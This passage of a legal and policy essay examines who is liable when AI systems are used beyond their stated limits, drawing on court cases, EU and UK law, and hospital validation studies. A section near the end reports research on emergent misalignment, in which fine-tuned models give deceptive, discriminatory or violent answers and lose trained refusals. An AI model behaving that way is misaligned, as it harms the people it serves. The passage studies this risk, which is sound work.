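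The terms are weakest against someone who never accepted them. One of the twelve cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate's position resembles Benavides Leon's. Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to pause the case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). That decision was procedural, but if both cases reach a verdict, they could show whether a jury treats a user and a bystander differently on nearly the same facts.

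*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went further on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that it provided a service and that the characters' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she held that the app is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. She also kept Google and the company's founders in the case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, says the judge found sufficient allegations that Google had significantly assisted the company and knew of the dangers.

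Conway's distinction helps plaintiffs more when they complain of a defect in the app, such as a missing age check, than when they complain of bad advice, which is closer to an idea or expression. The patient in case D would therefore do better to argue that the chatbot should have declined to rank emergency patients than that its ranking was wrong. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether the app was defective and no appeal court will review Conway's reasoning, which other judges can follow or not. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and bad publicity, so the settlement is not evidence that the claims were sound.

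Even where courts treat software as a product, the usual limits on product claims still apply. New York law requires a physical injury, so a federal court there dismissed claims that a platform had addicted its users, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies defending such cases.

The jury in *Benavides* could compare the use with a written limit, but this will also be harder to do for a chatbot. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator of a task-specific system can define the inputs and purpose it will meet, and test it within them. A general-purpose model has no such defined inputs or purpose, so a clause in its terms that forbids medical use does not show the limits of what was assessed. The company may have tested the model widely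 on medical questions and forbidden the use only to limit its liability.

### A vendor and its customers' hiring decisions

Contracts for business software often leave the final decision, and the responsibility for it, to the customer. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether this protects the vendor. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that the employers rejected him every time. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

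Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). American discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Lin reasoned that if Workday's software recommends some candidates and rejects others, the employers have delegated part of a traditional hiring function to it. That would not be true of a spreadsheet that only applies its user's filter. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim as a group.

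The two rulings suggest that a clause leaving the decision to the customer gives the provider limited protection when the software in practice makes part of that decision, though neither is a finding that the software discriminates. This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a customer that departs from the instructions. In Schnurr's example, the vendor whose screening tool the retailer used for promotions can reasonably say that nobody delegated that task to it.

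### Medical devices used off-label

Lawmakers in some fields have tried to decide in advance what happens when someone uses a product outside its maker's limits. In medicine, using a drug or device for a purpose its maker did not specify is called off-label use. It is common and often good practice, especially for children, because makers seldom test products on them.

Article 16 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, resembles the AI Act's rules on who becomes the provider. A distributor, importer or other person takes on the manufacturer's obligations if they sell a device under their own name, change the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modify it in a way that may affect its compliance. Someone who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose is exempt.

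Under the AI Act, a change of purpose makes someone the provider only if the system was not already high-risk. Article 16 of the device regulation has no such limit. This matters for case B, because a hospital that adopts a policy of discharging patients on their triage scores gives the device a new purpose and could be its manufacturer under Article 16 while remaining only a deployer under the AI Act. The hospital could answer that the device regulation defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states in its label, instructions and sales material, so a doctor's decision about one patient cannot change it. That argument is convincing for a single decision, but less so for a written policy that covers every patient in the department.

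The threshold for modifications is also slightly lower, because it is enough that compliance "may be affected". That would probably cover the retraining in case C. The hospital might then turn to Article 5(5), which lets health institutions make devices for their own use without a CE marking if they meet certain conditions. They must not transfer the device to another legal entity, and must document why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. A hospital whose older patients get unreliable scores from the standard tool already has part of that justification. It would still have to meet the AI Act's own requirements.

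American federal law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for any condition within a genuine doctor-patient relationship, but restricts what makers may promote. Approval can also protect the maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst after a doctor used it in a heavily calcified artery, against the label, and inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's maximum of eight. The Supreme Court rejected the patient's claims against the maker because the device had gone through premarket approval, the strictest federal review, and state law could not add to federal regulators' requirements.

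Medtronic won *Riegel* because a public authority had examined the device's design and warnings in detail, not because of the label itself. Most AI-based medical devices in the United States reach the market by a lighter route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court refused to treat that route as a general bar to claims. The AI Act allows providers of most Annex III systems to do an internal check, which is even less like the scrutiny that protected Medtronic in *Riegel*.

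### Britain's law on automated vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility before any accident. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally in particular locations and circumstances without a human controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. While an authorised feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. If the car asks that person to take over, the immunity ends after a set period.

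Under a 2018 Act, when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. If the insured person made software changes that the policy prohibits, the insurer may exclude cover for that person's own injuries, but it generally still has to pay other victims and can then seek the money from the person who made the changes.

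Under the 2024 Act, McGee's Tesla would not have qualified as self-driving because it needed a driver who watched the road, and he would have remained responsible for his driving. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people into thinking that it can drive itself. A company can commit that offence before anyone is hurt, whereas in *Benavides* the name "Autopilot" mattered only after someone had died. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works.

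This arrangement would be hard to copy for most AI systems. Driving is one task, with a public record of accidents and an insurance requirement that long predates the software. An authority could perhaps approve a triage tool for adult emergency departments on similar terms, but it could not list the circumstances in which a chatbot may be used.

### American statutes and bills

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both the hospital and the software company. Other defences remain, so each can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that the other was at fault.

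The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product-liability claim against their developers. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. Developers could not unreasonably limit their liability through contracts with deployers. In case C, the hospital would probably be liable for modifying the tool. Case A would be harder to classify, because a busy nurse may score a child without knowing about the age limit, and it is unclear whose intention would count.

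The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. Like every bill before the current Congress, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

In autumn 2026, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). California is seeking a similar result in court. Its lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety (Blycha and colleagues). The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

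Some legislators instead want to limit providers' liability. A Florida bill, SB 1616, would have done this for companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it next session, according to Electrek.

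## How much changes outside the assessed conditions

The courts in the American cases had to decide how much weight to give a maker's written limit. That limit matters more if the system performs differently beyond it. If small departures change little, the law can set a fixed threshold, such as the one-third compute threshold for modified models, and ignore changes below it. But if a small departure can invalidate the provider's assessment, someone has to retest the system well before that threshold. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals that checked commercial software on their own patients and from laboratory experiments on fine-tuned language models.

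### The same software in another hospital

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually judge such a tool by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a patient with the condition a higher score than a patient without it. A perfect tool has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model.

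In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent), yet it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 12 per cent of alerts were correct, so staff would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

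These results do not prove that the model was defective. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official American one and left out alerts that came after staff had acted. Some of the gap therefore comes from the stricter test rather than from different patients. A court hearing an injured patient's claim would have to decide which test reflects the safety that people may expect, and it couldn't decide that from one hospital's figure.

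*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 published checks of Epic's tools and combined the results for each tool.

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Combined AUROC in outside studies | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
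| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Patient no-show | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, kept almost all of its reported accuracy. The end-of-life index lost much more accuracy, but two of its three studies covered only cancer patients. The readmission tool was little better than chance for 467 patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital, scoring 0.51, but it scored 0.69 or more in every other group.

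The sepsis model's lowest and highest results both came from one network of nine hospitals. A rule based on departures handles this variation poorly, because moving a tool from one adult hospital to another usually isn't a departure. The triage provider's instructions cover hospital emergency departments in general, so a second hospital could follow them exactly and still get much worse scores than the first.

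Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For each system, they found the cut-off score that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, then compared the other results.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
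|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who are flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Chance that a flag is right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. Each health system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the four were running slightly different versions. The false-alarm rate also varied fourfold at the same sensitivity. The earlier prevalence calculation assumed that error rates were constant across departments, which was not true here. MetroHealth's flags were right more often than Michigan's, even though sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth.

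Wong and colleagues measured how accurate the predictions were, not whether patients did better. They also defined sepsis partly by doctors' orders for tests and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders, so the accuracy figures may be somewhat too high.

Other clinical models also lose varying amounts of performance in new settings. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), a review of models that predict kidney injury in intensive care, reports that AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside patients, and that two-thirds of the studies had not checked outside patients. Results for Parkinson's disease tests range more widely. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-wave test whose accuracy fell from 92.5 to 90.2 per cent, and a handwriting test whose accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to between 38 and 65 per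 cent on languages left out of its training. These are research models, not products with a CE marking, but they show that the size of the loss is hard to predict just from knowing that a setting is new.

### Children and older patients

The paediatric version of case A has a close parallel in medical imaging. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of adult-trained tools used on children's scans without adaptation. All but two reported worse performance. Tools for finding lung nodules detected 68 to 100 per cent of them in adults but 26 to 68 per cent in children. Results were worst for children aged two or under across all tasks.

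Several of the 20 studies reused the same patients, and many drew on a single hospital, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent tests. Their results still point in the same direction, which supports the argument that the triage company could foresee the danger. Laborie and colleagues also mention a 2022 warning from American radiologists that triage tools trained on adults could push important findings in children down the queue.

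A product's label may not show what its maker tested. Laborie and colleagues report that of 149 AI medical devices labelled for use on children in 2024, 28 had validation data that included children and 22 had only adult data. There was no information on the other 99. A hospital could therefore use a tool for its stated purpose on a type of patient it was never tested on.

A study from Freiburg found that an AI tool worked well on many of the children its certificate excluded. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR on 958 children aged 2 to 14. The tool reads chest X-rays and has European certification for patients aged 14 and over. Its overall AUROC was 0.94. Among children without a relevant finding, it correctly cleared 90 per cent of those aged 7 and over, but only 74 per cent of those under 7. One likely reason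 for the difference is the thymus, a gland that is large in small children and can look like an enlarged heart on an X-ray. Lunit gave technical support and is listed among the paper's affiliations, but had no part in the study's design or analysis.

The cut-off also mattered. Lunit recommends treating any score of 15 or more as positive, which suits adults, but the best cut-off for these children was 44.5. At 15, the tool caught 175 of 200 sick children and raised 134 false alarms. At 44.5, it would have caught 160 and raised about 58. The researchers chose 44.5 using the same children they tested it on, so it would probably do slightly worse on new patients. A hospital that used the adult cut-off on children would have more than twice as many false alarms, and the software would not warn staff about the problem.

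For case A, the Freiburg result means that an age limit marks where the company stopped testing, not where performance changes. A hospital that ignored the limit and used this X-ray tool on a ten-year-old would probably have got a good answer, but using it on a three-year-old would have been much riskier. A court can still hold the hospital careless for either child, because the hospital didn't know which result to expect.

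Age can cause problems in the other direction, as in case C. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) describes a fracture tool trained on younger patients that raised far more false alarms in an older group, so the hospital in case C had good reason to want a better fit.

### Fine-tuning a language model

The sepsis study gives some support for local retraining, since all four health systems fine-tuned the new version of the model and got better results than with version 1. But none of them tested the new version without fine-tuning, so nobody knows how much the local data helped. Epic had also built its model for hospitals to tune, whereas the triage company had not built its model for this.

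Fine-tuning a language model can also change behaviour unrelated to the new task. The software firm in the variant of case D tunes a chatbot on emergency records. It would naturally test whether the chatbot ranks patients correctly, but may not check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that ordinary medical fine-tuning brought no significant overall gain in safety. The UltraMedical family of models became consistently safer, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe families became less safe. The suggested explanation is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying, which may weaken the refusals its original developer trained into it, a likely hazard even for a careful firm with good data.

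Researchers have found larger changes with deliberately bad data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on computer code with hidden security flaws, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment". According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, because the team had picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the cause was the apparent intent behind the code rather than the code itself.

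*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing a copy of each trained on flawed code with one trained on secure code. The models were asked to complete neutral sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal of trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on flawed code described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, with misaligned results up by 13 percentage points on the general test and 23 points on a test of deception.

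Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs on code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one run of two. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training earlier avoided the problem while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill being taught. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is avoidable, which is reasonable for code. But when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became more misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing much of the skill. The test questions about harm and safety overlap with medical advice, so part of that result may reflect what the models were trained to do.

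Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, widened the test to eight open models, 13 sets of training data and eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Their score for each behaviour is

(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

A model that misbehaved on 20 per cent of questions before and 60 per cent after would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 points out of a possible 80. Average scores across all behaviours and data sets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. When the researchers trained a model on the same questions but with good answers, the score stayed close to zero.

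The score of 0.565 needs some caution because Ministral also lost general ability, and a less able model can fail these questions without behaving any differently towards people. Qwen's near-zero score may be due to the fine-tuning method, which reached less of that model's network. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once and used other language models to grade the answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more vulnerable, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, well below the level at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from code. The type of data also seems to matter more than size, since a 14-billion-parameter model had the worst average across the 13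 data sets. Neither group tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

The near-zero results in the controls are the most reassuring finding for the software firm. If its emergency records are sound, fine-tuning on them is unlikely to produce a model that threatens people. But a firm can't always tell whether its records are sound. If they include years of staff under-rating women's chest pain, the firm would unintentionally train the model on bad answers. None of these experiments tested that, and their bad data was far more uniform than a hospital's records would be.

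A short check may also miss the change. After fine-tuning on flawed code, the models in the later study gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. The data review that Hacker and Holweg propose would probably have missed this too, because nothing in the flawed code suggests discrimination.

Part of the weakness may be present in the original model. In the persona study, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of harmful training drew on. When they blocked the pattern during training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. If this holds for other models, it is a reason for the original developer to share responsibility for weaknesses that a customer's fine-tuning exposes.

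All these experiments measure answers to test questions, not injuries to people, and a model that gives a violent answer in the laboratory may never be asked a similar question in an emergency department. The results are evidence that an assessment of the original model may no longer describe the modified one. That is a good reason to test again, but it doesn't show how dangerous the product has become.

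### How small the training runs were

The models in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment were trained on 5,400 code examples, each used once. If each example had 500 words, the total would be 2.7 million words. For the model in the earlier example that was trained on 15 trillion words, the one-third threshold is roughly five trillion words, nearly two million times as much. Even the lowest fallback threshold in the earlier examples is about 20,000 times the size of this run.

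Any practical threshold that caught a run of this size would also catch almost every fine-tuned model in use, so a rule for such small changes would have to depend on test results.

### Changes the deployer did not make

A hospital can also end up outside the assessed conditions without doing anything, because a supplier updates the software. Epic's change from version 1 to version 2 shows that such an update can be a large improvement. In the comparison by Wong and colleagues, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems and version 2 had 0.82 to 0.92. Version 2 also did better at every site and every cut-off. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the less accurate version 1.

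The same update improved the model, but it could give staff more false alarms than they had planned for if their hospital kept its old alert cut-off. Both versions give scores from 0 to 100, but a given score means different things in each. Hospitals in the published studies of version 1 raised alerts at scores of 5, 6 or 8. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 on version 2 to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, and at that setting it flagged 17 per cent of patients without sepsis. It would have flagged more of them at the old cut-off of 6.

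Software built on a language model can change in similar ways when the vendor replaces the underlying model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned older and newer models from the same families on the same data. The average score, where lower is better, fell from 0.220 for Gemma-3-12B to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B, and from 0.197 for Qwen3-32B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The newer models also differ in size and design, so the software firm couldn't assume that the next version would improve too. If it moved its triage assistant to a new base model and repeated its fine-tuning, it could learn little about the new product from its old safety results.

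A change is harder to notice when one system's output feeds another. In Schnurr's chain of hospital systems, the ward monitor sets stricter alarm thresholds for patients the surgical risk system rates high-risk, and looser ones for the rest. The update that improved elderly patients' scores therefore also changed their alarms.

Schnurr gives no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how the improvement could do harm. Suppose that among 10,000 surgical patients, the update correctly moves 800 elderly people from the high-risk group to the low-risk one, because the old version overstated their risk. Fifty of them still deteriorate on the ward. If the strict thresholds catch 90 per cent of such cases and the loose ones 60 per cent, the monitor flagged 45 of these patients before the update and flags 30 after it. Fifteen more people deteriorate without an alarm, although the risk scores are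 more accurate and the monitor has not changed.

The hospital might accept this in exchange for fewer false alarms among the other 750, but only if it knew. The risk system's vendor would see better results in its own tests, and the monitor's vendor would have no new version to test. The 15 missed patients would appear only in a test of the two systems together, on patients scored by the updated risk system.

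## Who can see the departure and prevent it

The hospital in that last example would have tested the two systems together only if someone had told it about the update. The same problem arises in ordinary departures. People who hold the deployer responsible assume that it knows the context best, and people who hold the maker responsible assume that it can design its product to prevent predictable mistakes. Each assumption holds for only some uses, so it matters what each party can observe and how burdensome prevention would be for it.

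### The cheapest way to avoid an accident

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. On this view, the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply, even if someone else behaved worse. Two years later, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. This version suits AI better, because a party that could prevent a harm cheaply will not do so if it does not know the harm is likely.

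In the earlier example, 100 of the 500 hospitals ignore the instructions and cause accidents costing €300,000 a year. Suppose a precaution by the provider would prevent 95 per cent of that cost, and precautions by the 100 hospitals would prevent 80 per cent. The table shows the yearly cost of each precaution plus the cost of the accidents that would still happen.

| Departure | If the provider acts | If the 100 hospitals act |
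|---|---|---|
| Staff use the adult triage tool on children | Age check: €20,000 + €15,000 = €35,000 | Staff training: €100,000 + €60,000 = €160,000 |
| Doctors discharge patients on a low score | Audits of all 500 hospitals: €500,000 + €15,000 = €515,000 | Written discharge rule: €50,000 + €60,000 = €110,000 |
| Staff triage with a general chatbot | Filter: €50,000, plus €400,000 in useful medical answers it blocks, + €15,000 = €465,000 | Blocking the chatbot on ward computers: €100,000 + €60,000 = €160,000 |

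The provider can prevent accidents at the lowest cost when staff score children. If the law made only the hospitals pay for accidents, each would train its staff, because €1,000 of training saves it €2,400 in expected accident costs. The total cost would still be €125,000 a year higher than with the age check.

When doctors use the score to discharge patients, making only the provider pay for accidents would not prevent any. The audits cost €500,000 and save €285,000, so the provider would skip them and pay for the accidents instead. Making the hospitals pay would cut the total cost to €110,000.

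The chatbot company can at least see the triage questions, but its filter also blocks useful answers. If a better filter blocked only triage, the company's total would fall to €65,000 and it would become the cheapest avoider, even though nobody had changed their behaviour. A court applying this test would therefore need to know what filters could do at the time of the accident.

Bargaining could also correct a bad allocation of liability, as the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960. If the hospitals had to pay for accidents to children, they could each give the provider €200 a year to add the age check. But the 100 hospitals would first have to discover that they share a problem, and some may not know that their staff score children.

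### A party that cannot pay

Calabresi's test assumes that the party facing liability can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell examined what happens when it can't. Someone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause has too little reason to take care, because they can lose only what they own.

Suppose the software firm that fine-tunes a chatbot into a triage assistant owns €50,000, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the assistant causes €600,000 of harm. The expected harm is €30,000 a year, so a yearly safety test that costs €10,000 and removes the risk is worth doing. But the firm can lose no more than the €50,000 it owns, so its own expected loss is only €2,500 a year and it saves money by skipping the test. It also has little reason to buy insurance, which would mostly protect the victims.

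This weakens the view that whoever changed the use should answer for it alone, since many of the firms that make such changes are small. One remedy is to make a richer party liable as well. The Product Liability Directive does this when a defect in the chatbot company's model contributed to the harm, which gives the company a reason to check which firms build medical products on its model. Shavell's other remedy, in earlier work, was safety regulation, which requires care in advance, as the AI Act's conformity assessment does. Fines are as hard to collect as damages from a company with no assets, but an authority can still order the product off the market.

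### What each party can observe

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider that runs the model on its own servers | Prompts, answers and volume of use for each account | What staff did with an answer, and what happened to the patient |
| Developer that publishes the model's parameters | Public discussion and some download counts | Most uses and modifications |
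| Software firm that adapts a model | Its own training data and tests | The original training, and practice on the ward |
| Hospital | Patients, staffing, outcomes and its own logs | Training data, failed tests and known limits |

A provider has less oversight than the first row suggests. In case D, the chatbot company could notice that one account was describing sick people all night, but it could not tell whether a nurse was following the advice or checking a decision already made. Schnurr points out that even a general-purpose provider with few customers may know little about how they integrate its system. Some model companies also let business customers choose not to have their prompts stored, and privacy law restricts reading health records.

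Companies that publish their models' parameters give up most of this oversight, because anyone can run a copy on their own machines. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus amendment, ties what legislators expect of a provider to the control it has kept, though only for the ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent. Under the recital, providers that keep effective control, for instance through a platform or web interface, could be expected to follow up and report misuse, and what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

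That is sensible as long as losing control does not become an excuse, because the developer chooses to publish the parameters and can test the safeguards first. Someone else may still be able to see an open model in use. CERRE (2025), the think tank that published Schnurr's papers, says cloud and model platforms could be pivotal for monitoring risks, although the AI Act barely considers them. A platform that hosts a modified open model knows at least which customer is running it.

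Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a professional user may not know about a risk that arose earlier in the supply chain. The supplier may keep the risk confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may appear only when several companies' products work together. Better disclosure solves only the first problem. The fragile refusals in the software firm's chatbot might be an example of the second, since the original developer may never have tested how fine-tuning affects them. Schnurr's four linked hospital systems are an example of the third.

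Managers may not see what their own staff do, either. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. The figure is self-reported and includes breaches such as pasting company data into public tools, so it does not measure how often people use an AI system outside its intended purpose. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a hospital always knows about case D. But the hospital can find out more easily than the chatbot company, by asking its staff or checking which websites ward computers visit.

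### What suppliers tell their customers

Public disclosure by model companies has worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually, found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but said less about their methods, whether outsiders took part, and whether test questions had also appeared in the training data. A hospital or software firm needs to know about that overlap to judge whether a good medical score would hold up on new patients. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, placed in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

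The index scores what companies publish, so it may miss what a paying customer learns under a confidentiality agreement. It also predates enforcement of the AI Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models.

Article 25(4), the rule on written agreements, entitles providers of high-risk systems to more from their suppliers. In spring 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend these supplier duties to general-purpose model providers. The text on the AI Act Service Desk now lists "AI model" among the things a supplier may provide.

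*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists what a supplier might have to share, including average performance, how much performance varies between settings, events that could make it deteriorate, known vulnerabilities and updates. It distinguishes information the supplier sends unprompted from information the customer requests. Updates belong in the first group because a customer cannot ask about a change it does not know about.

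The rule has gaps in the cases where a departure is hardest to see:

- It covers suppliers and the provider of a high-risk system, so a hospital that remains a deployer has no claim under it.
- Information flows only towards the provider. The software firm does not have to tell the chatbot company what it built.
- In Schnurr's hospital, the vendor of the surgical risk score may have no contract with the vendor of the ward monitor that relies on it. Only the hospital deals with both.
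- An AI agent may call an outside service, such as a search engine, while it is working. That service's owner may not know that a high-risk system uses it, and can hardly have signed an agreement.

Free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement requirement, but general-purpose models are not. Read literally, this means a company that publishes an open general-purpose model must have a written agreement with every provider of a high-risk system built on it, including providers it has never heard of.

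Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. Each supplier would then collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. A supplier could also avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk use in its terms, unless its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew of the use and had accepted it. This would make the rule workable, but one uncooperative company could stop the information from being passed on, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely does not specify what suppliers further up owe each other. The limit would also give a model company a reason not to ask what its customers build, so the exception for known uses should also apply when it had obvious signs of the use.

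The AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms for these agreements. They could help small firms, which otherwise have to accept whatever a large AI model company offers. But the provision on these terms still lists only tools, services, components and processes. The legislators did not add "AI model" there, although a model can count as a component.

Another gap is that those who modify a system appear to have no duty to tell its original provider. Providers of many high-risk systems must register them in an EU database, so the triage company could search there for retrained versions of its tool. It would find only those whose modifiers had realised they had become providers.

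### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply some of that data, and Article 26 requires them to tell the provider, where relevant, what their own monitoring shows. If the triage tool sends back the age of each patient it scores, the company will see within weeks which hospitals use it on children. It will not see discharge decisions unless a hospital reports them, and a hospital that has broken the instructions may prefer not to report them.

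The system's own logs help reveal some departures. High-risk systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and the provider must keep the logs it controls. According to Schnurr, however, a provider that uses a model through an API typically cannot access the model's logs. After an accident, the software firm might be able to show what its assistant displayed to the nurse but not what the chatbot company's model received. The Act's rules on serious incidents require the system's provider to investigate but do not require its suppliers to help. Any duty to help has to come from the agreement under Article 25(4).

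Monitoring can increase the company's legal risk. Once its data shows children in the queue, it can no longer say that it did not foresee them, and a court will ask why it did not add an age check. If monitoring were voluntary, this would be a good reason not to do it. A duty to monitor removes that choice, but the company still decides which data the tool sends back. Authorities should therefore check whether a monitoring plan would detect the misuses listed in the provider's own risk file.

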